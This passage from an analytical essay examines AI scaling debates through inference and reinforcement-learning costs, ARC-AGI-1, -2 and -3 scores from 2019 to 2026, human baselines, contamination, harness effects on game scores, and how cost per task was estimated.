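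In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a second essay from October 2025, Ord examined charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised scores on a mathematics contest from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised them only from about 33% to 66%, so he estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase.

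Companies could afford such increases because they had been spending very little on reinforcement learning. If pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both cost 100, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 200 to 1,100. Ord thought the leading companies were near this point and would soon run out of cheap gains from reinforcement learning. They would then have to rely on longer reasoning, which they must pay for every time someone uses the model.

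Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that models need longer outputs to benefit from reinforcement learning, but disputes the rest of Ord's forecast. OpenAI removed the compute figures from its o1 chart, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points on an unlabelled axis. Better methods can also change those slopes. Khatri's team developed a recipe that improved more than twice as steeply as a standard one. Newer models also need fewer tokens to match old results. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December.

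Ord also assumed that gains from pretraining had stalled, but the OpenAI results that Cotra and Denain examined show the loss falling faster in 2026. His broader concern does not depend on that assumption. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he writes that exponential growth in inputs may be "masking fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms", a view close to Chollet's.

### Paying more for the same task or for a larger one

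A rising bill does not always mean falling efficiency. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates paying more for the same task from paying more because the task is larger. He proposes measuring an AI system's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same work. In this invented example, the AI bill rises tenfold in both rows:

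| What changes | Cost of human work | Cost of AI | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, more computation | $100, then $100 | $5, then $50 | 5%, then 50% |
| Larger task | $100, then $1,000 | $5, then $50 | 5%, then 5% |

In the first row, one more tenfold increase would bring the AI's cost to $500, five times that of a person. In the second, the increases could continue for as long as models can handle larger tasks. Greenblatt suspected most progress in 2025 was of the second kind, although he thought results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost.

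ARC-AGI-2 belongs in the first row because the puzzles stay the same size however much a system spends on them. People took 2.7 minutes per puzzle on average, which would cost $1.35 at a wage of $30 an hour. Gemini 3 Pro cost 60% of that amount on its own and about 23 times that amount with Poetiq's loop. Greenblatt's distinction therefore doesn't justify the high cost of the Poetiq result, though it may justify rising costs in areas such as software, where models have taken on longer projects.

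Ord replied, based on METR's data about the cost of tasks of different lengths, that the best operating points for newer models still seemed to be getting more expensive, even per hour of equivalent human work. Greenblatt answered that the data came from stopping agents early, which makes an agent look bad at a low budget if it finishes the important work only at the end. Ord accepted the point. METR (2026) judged in a July note that on most current tasks, extra spending stops helping AI agents sooner than it stops helping people. Researchers would have to optimize each model's setup for each budget to see how much of the rise in cost comes from larger tasks.

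## What the ARC-AGI puzzle scores show, 2019 to 2026

Language models scored close to zero on the original ARC-AGI puzzles for four years, then passed 75% before the end of 2024. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best score rose from about 3% to 95.8% in a year and a half. Both camps cite these gains, but when and how quickly scores rose depends partly on how the foundation chose the puzzles.

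### Scores by date

| Date | System | Task set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Not stated | 0% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Not stated | 5% | |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | Semi-private | 75.7% | |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | Semi-private | 87.5% | |
| April–May 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | Semi-private | 53% | 2.9% |
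| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, newer version | Semi-private | 96% | 84.6% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | | 95.8% |

The scores up to December 2024 come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) give the scores for GPT-5.2 Pro and the two early-2026 systems in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles. The last score also comes from ARC Prize, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It is for semi-private puzzles, like ARC Prize's other leading scores for commercial models.

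The foundation tested o3-preview before OpenAI released o3. OpenAI later confirmed that the released product was a different model, so the lower score in April 2025 does not mean that one model got worse.

### Why a long flat stretch can end in a steep rise

A test registers progress only while a system's ability is close to the difficulty of the puzzles. Far below that level a system fails almost everything, and far above it a system passes almost everything. A logistic curve describes this:

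score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here a is the system's ability, d is the typical difficulty of the puzzles, and k is larger when the puzzles are more similar in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used the same idea to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. In the invented example below, ability rises by one unit every year and both tests have a difficulty of 5.

| Year (and ability) | Wide range of difficulty (k = 0.5) | Narrow range (k = 2) |
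|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 27% | 2% |
| 4 | 38% | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 62% | 88% |
| 7 | 73% | 98% |

The system improves at the same rate throughout, but on the narrow test it seems to stall for three years and then gains 76 points in the next two. ARC-AGI's designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for current AI. This excludes the easiest and hardest material and ensures that scores start near zero.

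The curve can also show whether real progress was steady. The odds of solving a puzzle are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If ability grows steadily, the odds grow by the same factor each year. On the narrow test above, that factor is about 7.4.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was not steady in this sense. GPT-4o scored 5%, or odds of about 0.05, and o3-preview scored 75.7%, or odds of about 3.1, a 59-fold increase within a year. If the odds had grown that fast every year since 2020, GPT-3 would have solved about one puzzle in 230 million. Using the released o3's score of 53% instead of the preview's gives one in four million. Both rates are implausibly low, since random guessing would fill a two-by-two grid correctly once in 10,000 tries. The narrow range of difficulty probably hid some slow progress before 2024, but progress also sped up sharply when reasoning models arrived.

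The odds of solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle rose about 40-fold in the eight months to December 2025, more than fourfold in the next two months, and about fourfold in the nine months after that. Some of the early rise came between two consecutive OpenAI models, with GPT-5.1 scoring 17.6% and GPT-5.2 scoring 52.9%, according to the website IntuitionLabs. The slower growth near the top of the scale is harder to interpret because by then the score depended on a few puzzles that may be unusually hard or ambiguous.

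Vahdati and colleagues report that every type of system scores two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and conclude that AI has a fundamental weakness in combining rules. The gap varies more widely among the frontier systems in the table. The released o3 scored 18 times lower on ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 Pro 1.7 times lower, Opus 4.6 1.4 times lower and the newer Deep Think 1.1 times lower.

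Greater reliability alone could shrink the gap in this way. Suppose that an older puzzle takes two steps of reasoning, a newer one takes six, and one wrong step ruins the answer:

| Chance of getting each step right | Two-step puzzle | Six-step puzzle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 12% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 98% | 94% | 1.04 |

A system that becomes more reliable at single steps improves most on the long puzzles, even if it gains no separate ability to combine rules. The weakness that Vahdati and colleagues describe was real in 2025, but frontier models had mostly overcome it on these puzzles by late 2026.

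### What each side predicted

In the December 2024 announcement of o3's results, Chollet wrote that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with high compute, while he expected a smart person to score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort, so his forecast was right by a wide margin, although the high-compute preview might have done better. He made no forecast for o3's successors. Gemini 3 Pro passed 30% within a year, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored three times as high as Gemini 3 Pro a year after that.

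Chollet also wrote that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Results from the 2024 contest support this claim. The best score under the contest's strict hardware limits rose from 33% to 55.5%, and ARC Prize (2024) was surprised that scores rose at much the same pace on a second leaderboard, which allowed large commercial models and about 1,000 times the compute. Before o3, entrants with far more compute had not found a good way to use it on these puzzles.

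The scaling forecasts by Altman and Amodei don't include ARC-AGI scores, so these tests can't directly confirm or refute them. But Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources suggests that each tenfold increase in resources should bring a similar gain. The o3-preview results are a rare case in which only inference compute changed. A 172-fold increase raised the model's semi-private score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. Two settings are too few to show that the gains follow a logarithm, but they do show that more compute alone raised a fixed model's score, though at a high cost.

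At that rate, raising the score from 75.7% to GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% would have taken about 600 times more inference compute. GPT-5.2 Pro instead reached that score a year later for a small fraction of o3-preview's cost. Most of the gain must have come from how OpenAI trained the newer model, which could mean more training compute, better methods or more practice on similar puzzles.

Newer models also gain little from extra thinking after a certain point. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at low reasoning effort, 71.7% at medium and 72.1% at high.

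An outside observer made a more precise forecast in the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, admitting surprise at Deep Think's 85% and predicting that no system would ever score above 95%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% exceeds that limit by the equivalent of one puzzle in a set of 120.

### Contamination and knowledge overfitting

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 puzzles. The rules allowed this, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for practice. But ARC Prize had no version of the model without this training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training helped.

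Comparing o3-preview's public and semi-private scores partly tests whether it memorised solutions from the internet. If it had, it should have done much better on the public evaluation puzzles than on the semi-private ones.

| Setting | Public evaluation (400 puzzles) | Semi-private (100 puzzles) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 attempts | 82.8% | 75.7% | 7.1 points |
| 1,024 attempts | 91.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 points |

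With only 100 semi-private puzzles, chance alone would often produce differences of 4 or 5 points. Memorisation would produce gaps in this direction, but these gaps are too small to establish that it happened, and the public puzzles may have been a little easier. Even if every extra point on the public puzzles came from memorised answers, the semi-private scores would still be far above GPT-4o's 5%.

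The company Poetiq also found, in its own analysis, that many of the language models it built on did significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In November 2025 Poetiq announced a score above 60% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize then verified a score of 54% on semi-private puzzles for a version that used only Gemini 3 Pro.

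Chollet and colleagues describe a subtler problem that keeping the puzzles secret does not prevent, which they call knowledge overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Knowledge overfitting can happen even though every hidden puzzle is new:

1. The same designers make the public and hidden puzzles in the same style, so the rules behind them resemble one another.
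2. A model trains on the public puzzles, and perhaps on many synthetic variations.
3. It learns which kinds of rule tend to occur, such as filling enclosed shapes or extending lines.
4. On a hidden puzzle, it needs only to adapt a familiar rule, where a newcomer would have to discover one.

A model that has trained on ARC puzzle data may solve the test puzzles, but its high score shows less about how it would handle unfamiliar problems. Chollet and colleagues believe that models had been trained on such data for both puzzle tests by the end of 2025, "accidentally or intentionally". Their main evidence is a transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names for grids that contained only numbers.

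The transcript is limited evidence of memorisation. Anyone could learn from a description of the tests that 3 stands for green, and knowing this part of the format does not reveal the rule of a new puzzle. People also improve at a type of puzzle with practice, without memorising the answers. The released o3 provides stronger evidence that familiarity with the format is not enough to score well, because it did far worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 although the format had not changed.

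Familiarity with the puzzles' rules may also have raised scores. The foundation published hundreds of new training puzzles with ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, and scores began to climb steeply later that year. Developers may have trained heavily on those puzzles, their models may have become better reasoners, or both. A researcher could test whether a model relies on the format by replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols, but would need puzzles built on unfamiliar kinds of rule to test for knowledge overfitting.

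A score of 95.8% on unseen puzzles counts in full as a measure of skill, but under Chollet's 2019 definition it is weaker evidence of intelligence if the model practised on similar puzzles. Companies have not disclosed the information, mainly lists of training data, needed to determine how much weaker.

### When models passed human level

ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. These figures measure different things, so the higher score does not mean that people find the newer test easier.

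The 98% human score on ARC-AGI-1 comes from the better of two people who tried the 100 private puzzles. The other scored 97%, and together they solved every puzzle. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is a panel's collective score. Usually nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them solved it at least in part. No individual is known to have solved all 120 semi-private puzzles.

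A panel score of this kind resembles a model's pass@k score, with different people in place of repeated attempts. If each of nine people has a 53% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is about 99%, so a panel can score almost 100% even though its average member fails nearly half the time. Some very hard puzzles also meet the two-person requirement by luck. A puzzle that only one person in nine can solve has a 26% chance of meeting it.

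The forum post on the human baseline estimates the average human score from a chart in ARC Prize's paper. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private puzzle solved it, which gives 53% or less. Vahdati and colleagues report higher averages, 60% for an individual tester and 75% for the share of people who solve a typical puzzle. The post suggests that the 75% mostly reflects the large and easier public training set, and notes that it is unclear which puzzles the 60% covers. Vahdati and colleagues also write that people maintain near-perfect accuracy on every version of the test, but that is true only of panels.

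The best evidence of how well ordinary people do on ARC-AGI-1 comes from LeGris and colleagues at New York University, who recruited 1,729 crowd-workers online. According to the post, the workers averaged 76% on the public training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues give 77% for the evaluation puzzles, but they may have confused the two sets, because 77% is so close to the training figure.

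The date on which AI reached human level depends on which of these figures one chooses:

| Test | Human figure | Score | First system in the records above to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average crowd-worker, public evaluation | 64% | o3-preview, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Better of two testers, private | 98% | None by February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, semi-private | 53% or less | Poetiq and GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 |
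| ARC-AGI-2 | Average tester, set unclear | 60% | Opus 4.6 or Deep Think, early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Share of people who solve a typical puzzle | 75% | Deep Think, early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Chollet's estimate for a smart person | 95% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Panel | 100% | None |

On ARC-AGI-2, the choice changes the date by almost a year. The date also depends on which puzzles are used. Poetiq passed 60% on the public set in November 2025, before any system had passed that score on the semi-private set.

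The average of 53% probably understates what people can do. The testers, 407 members of the public, had 90 minutes each and earned $5 for every puzzle they solved, plus an attendance fee. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible would have skipped the difficult puzzles. Chollet's 95% may be too high, because it was an estimate and nobody has published scores on the semi-private set from a group of careful, motivated people.

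The post also considers whether people scored poorly because some puzzles have several equally good answers. The foundation's launch announcement acknowledges that some ambiguity is deliberate, and solvers get two attempts partly for that reason. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 95.8% makes ambiguity an unlikely explanation for most failures. If a large share of the puzzles had three or four equally valid answers, even a perfect reasoner with two attempts would score well below that, unless it had learned from the public puzzles which answers the designers tend to prefer.

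## What the ARC-AGI-3 game scores show about models and test software

By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could solve 92.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it scored only 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the games, depending on the harness, which is the software that feeds a model inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Changing the harness doesn't change the trained network, so any gain from it requires no extra training compute.

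### How the score is calculated

ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. The score for a completed level is

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores zero. *VISTA* (2026) and *OPINE-World* (2026), which both describe agents for these games, give the same formula, and *OPINE-World* identifies it as the one behind the official scorecards. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text limits a level to 115%.

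ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level. If the number of players is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. Suppose five people finish a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 45 actions. The baseline, h, is then 20. An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%. An agent that takes 40 actions scores 25%, whereas a plain ratio would give it 50%. An agent that takes 16 actions would score 156%, but the cap limits its score to 115%.

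Each level's weight in the game score is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. An agent that finishes four levels of an invented five-level game might score as follows:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
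| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.46 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 43%. A second cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. Here it would limit the score to 10/15, or 67%. The overall result is the average of the scores for all games.

The formula counts the moves an agent makes in the real game, but not its tokens, dollar cost, thinking time or calls to software tools. An agent that has written an accurate copy of a game as a program can therefore try a million moves in the copy without any of them counting toward its score.

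To save money, ARC Prize stops an official run once the agent has used five times the human baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that late would earn less than 4%. But agents play the levels in order, so one stopped on level 2 also loses the later levels, which carry more weight. The cutoff could lower scores more than the paper suggests for an agent that is slow to discover a game's rules but quick afterwards.

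### What 100% means for people and for AI

People usually score below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 public games, and players finished every level in 145 (42%) of them. Completion ranged from all ten players in one game to two of 14 in another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%. The baseline for each level includes only people who completed it, so on hard levels an agent is compared with the more successful players.

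In *momom2's shortform*, a forum user objects that the scoring penalizes any result below the human level and hides any result above it, which makes it close to a yes-or-no measure of matching the best human. This overstates the penalty, since an agent that needs 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44%. But the scoring does hide results above the human level, because an agent reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline and further savings earn nothing. With its best-performing type of harness, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average, but a much smaller lead would have earned the same score.

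### Scores from March to December 2026

The scores below are for the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize now reports scores with a standard harness, which is the same for every company, and with a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features a company built for its own models.

| Model | Tested | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About June | 1.5% | |
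| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. In November, Mowshowitz had given a different standard score for Fable 5.2, 79%. ARC Prize's results table lists only the 97.7% for that model, which must be its adapter score, so the table can't show which standard score is right. Fable 5.2 ranks first on the standard harness with either figure. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with adapters, but the last three models' adapter scores are within three points of each other, so the test now barely distinguishes them.

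Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage made this mistake, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. On the same harness, the score still rose about 55 points in two months.

Some of the early gains are less certain because ARC Prize changed the test after launch. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 ARC Prize moved the baseline from the second-best player to the median and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. It had found a level where an unlucky early choice made the best possible action count unreachable. In the example with five players, the old baseline would have been 17 instead of 20, and the agent that took 25 actions would have scored 46% instead of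 64%. ARC Prize estimated the overall effect at about half a point, which is trivial compared with Astra's score but as large as the best score at launch. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize also reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward.

OpenAI also revised some figures, and these are the revisions that Constantin reported. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of the GPT-6 launch post and found five altered metrics. TNW's examples concern hallucinations, mathematics, software exploits and health, not the games. OpenAI's figure for the games did change before publication, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. ARC Prize's table has nearly the same two results, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. They differ by less than one game is worth in a set of 55. Chollet also gave Astra's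 standard score as 66% in a post, while the table lists 62.7%.

### What the standard harness discards

The standard harness gives the model a short instruction to play a game and try to win, but no tools. The model's visible reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes, but OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and it had to work out the game again each time.

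The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 screens. People need about 50 actions to finish one late level of a public game, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it.

In July OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised old context instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. The gain can't come from more training compute, because the weights were the same,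 or from longer reasoning, because the model wrote less.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by rejecting harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepting general settings that every customer can use. He said that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but that he could tolerate this if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. OpenAI's result did not show that Sol was better than Opus 5, because Sol's 38.3% came from public games and Opus 5's 30.2% apparently came from semi-private ones. Sol had scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones when it played both sets on the standard harness.

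### Astra's costs at different reasoning levels

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard cost per game | Standard score | Adapter cost per game | Adapter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $475 | 62.7% | $315 | 98.6% |
| Extra high | $678 | 59.3% | $330 | 98.4% |
| High | $740 | 54.8% | $342 | 99.9% |
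| Medium | $874 | 38.6% | $351 | 98.4% |
| Low | $694 | 17.5% | $387 | 98.0% |
| None | $905 | 35.2% | $426 | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, maximum effort was cheaper than medium effort because Astra needed fewer moves, and a model pays to read its context again at every move. As a rough model,

cost of a game = number of moves × (cost of reading + cost of thinking)

Suppose reading costs 20 cents per move. At medium effort, thinking adds 5 cents per move and the model needs 2,000 moves, so the run costs $500. At maximum effort, thinking adds 20 cents per move but the model needs only 800 moves, so the run costs $320. The total falls by 36% even though thinking costs four times as much per move. Astra's medium-effort run cost 1.8 times as much as its maximum-effort run. If its moves also cost more at maximum effort, the medium-effort run must have taken more than 1.8 times as many moves.

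Low effort breaks the pattern, costing less than medium effort and getting the worst score in the table. The lower cost may be due to the rule that stops an agent at five times the baseline, because an agent that gets stuck early plays short games.

Oddly, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain the result. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. The difference could also be due to chance, because each setting was run only once. With no reasoning, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. There should have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, which suggests that much of the adapter's benefit came from better access to earlier screens and moves.

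Better memory helped more than any amount of extra reasoning without it. With the adapter, extra reasoning raised the score by at most three points, though it still lowered the cost. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

### Schema and Nvidia's harness

Other researchers built harnesses that also tell the model how to approach a game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema, which has a model work somewhat like a physicist:

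1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules of the game as a program.
3. The harness checks the program's predictions against the record of past moves.
4. The model revises the program where the predictions fail.
5. It plans its next moves inside the program before making them in the game.

The Schema system scored 98.98% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing the models' weights. The official score for Opus 4.8 was 1.5%, but that was on the semi-private games. *Schema* (2026), the paper on the system, used only the public games because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use.

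Reruns also raised the scores. Whenever a game scored below 80, the team ran it again with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. If each run were equally likely to score 0 or 100, a single run would average 50 and the better of two would average 75.

Nvidia's researchers raised Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score from about 30% to 100% by adding a supervisor that managed its memory, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch story. The digest does not specify which games they used. Outside researchers normally have access only to the public games, so the 100% may not be comparable with ARC Prize's 30.2%.

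A perfect score on the public games proves little by itself, because ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Anyone who designs a harness after studying these games may also build in hints unintentionally.

### Whether the test hid the ability or the harness supplied it

GPT-5.6 Sol offers the clearest comparison, because three harnesses ran it on the same public games.

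| Harness | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old context compressed | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

The first gain is good evidence that the model already had an ability the test didn't show. OpenAI's two settings contain no information about the games and match the conditions in which it trains its models. Human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so discarding the model's reasoning put it at a disadvantage.

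ARC Prize can answer that the standard harness lets a model write down whatever it needs, and that a future AGI should manage under those conditions. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, which shows that a model can do well with notes alone. Deciding what to write down is a real skill that the standard harness measures, so a low score may reflect poor note-taking even when the model understands the game.

The rise from 38.3% to 95.4% fits the view that the harness supplied a missing idea. Sol already had its memory back, yet it did far better when Schema made it write the rules as a program and test them. People devised that procedure, and it resembles the combination of neural networks and explicit programs that critics of scaling have long recommended. Part of the gain may come from the second runs and from hints about the public games. Still, harnesses can work on games their designers have not seen.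 *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for a system that ran on one graphics card.

ARC Prize's own early tests gave mixed results. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games, but the first result contradicts this because that game was not one of the three. A fairer conclusion is that the benefit carried over to some games and not others. The game on which the harness failed was also among the hardest for people, and only two of 14 finished it.

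By September, a model could do without Schema's instructions. Astra scored 99.9% with only its memory preserved. In a separate test, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG to let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Schema had made earlier models follow much the same steps.

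*ARC-AGI-3* had predicted in the spring that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside models, as chain of thought did. Both critics and supporters of scaling can cite that history, since people had the idea first but a general model soon no longer needed them to supply it. OpenAI has not said whether it trained Astra on similar games. If it did, ARC Prize would attribute part of the score to a form of overfitting, even though the semi-private games were new to the model.

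The harness cannot fully explain either case. The score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra on the standard harness, so most of the gain must have come from the model, through more compute, better training methods or more practice.

### Astra's notes and Marcus's reading

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. In a game with bars that change length, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered plan for the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Another, "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)", records where to click for each operation. In a different game, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the turn, the player's position, what they are carrying and which way they are facing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. It describes them as an algebraic shorthand, but not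 a full programming language.

Marcus had some reason to feel vindicated. He has campaigned for explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate, which he calls "symbolic world models" in a passage quoted by the forum user gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*. The notes fit that description well and support his claim that such models help with unfamiliar problems.

The notes give less support to Marcus's claim that engineers must combine neural networks with separate symbolic machinery. On the standard harness, the network that wrote the notes reads them at the next turn and works out what follows, much as it would with notes in English. No program executes them. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra learned to write this way in general training. Supporters of scaling would expect this, because compact notation is an efficient way to keep track of a game when only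 the visible reply carries over to the next turn. The PRO-LONG runs are better evidence for Marcus because a conventional computer executed the programs that the network wrote, although Astra did not need that help to finish the games.

The notes may also matter less than they seem to. They come from a setting in which the model has to write down any information it will need later, and Astra's best score on the standard harness was 62.7%. Its reasoning was hidden in the adapter runs that reached 99.9%, so outsiders can't tell whether it used the same shorthand there. ARC Prize could measure how much the notes contribute by rewriting them in ordinary prose, or swapping a few of the symbols, and checking how much worse Astra plays.

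## What a falling cost per task measures

The 390-fold fall in the cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle comes from comparing two OpenAI systems. In December 2024, o3-preview scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle.

Critics of scaling had expected the cost per task to fall. When Chollet announced the o3 results for ARC Prize, he wrote that cost-performance would probably improve "quite dramatically" and that such systems would soon compete with human work on price. The causes of such a fall are more informative than its size, and they vary widely between comparisons.

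### How ARC Prize estimated o3-preview's cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so it had no price. ARC Prize estimated its cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model generated by the list price of a product that seemed similar, and has twice changed which product it uses.

In December 2024 ARC Prize put the six-attempt run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677. The run used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of $60 per million. In March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, and in December 2025 to o3-pro's price of $80 per million. Applying each price to the tokens that o3-preview used on the 100 semi-private puzzles gives these costs:

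| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,200 |
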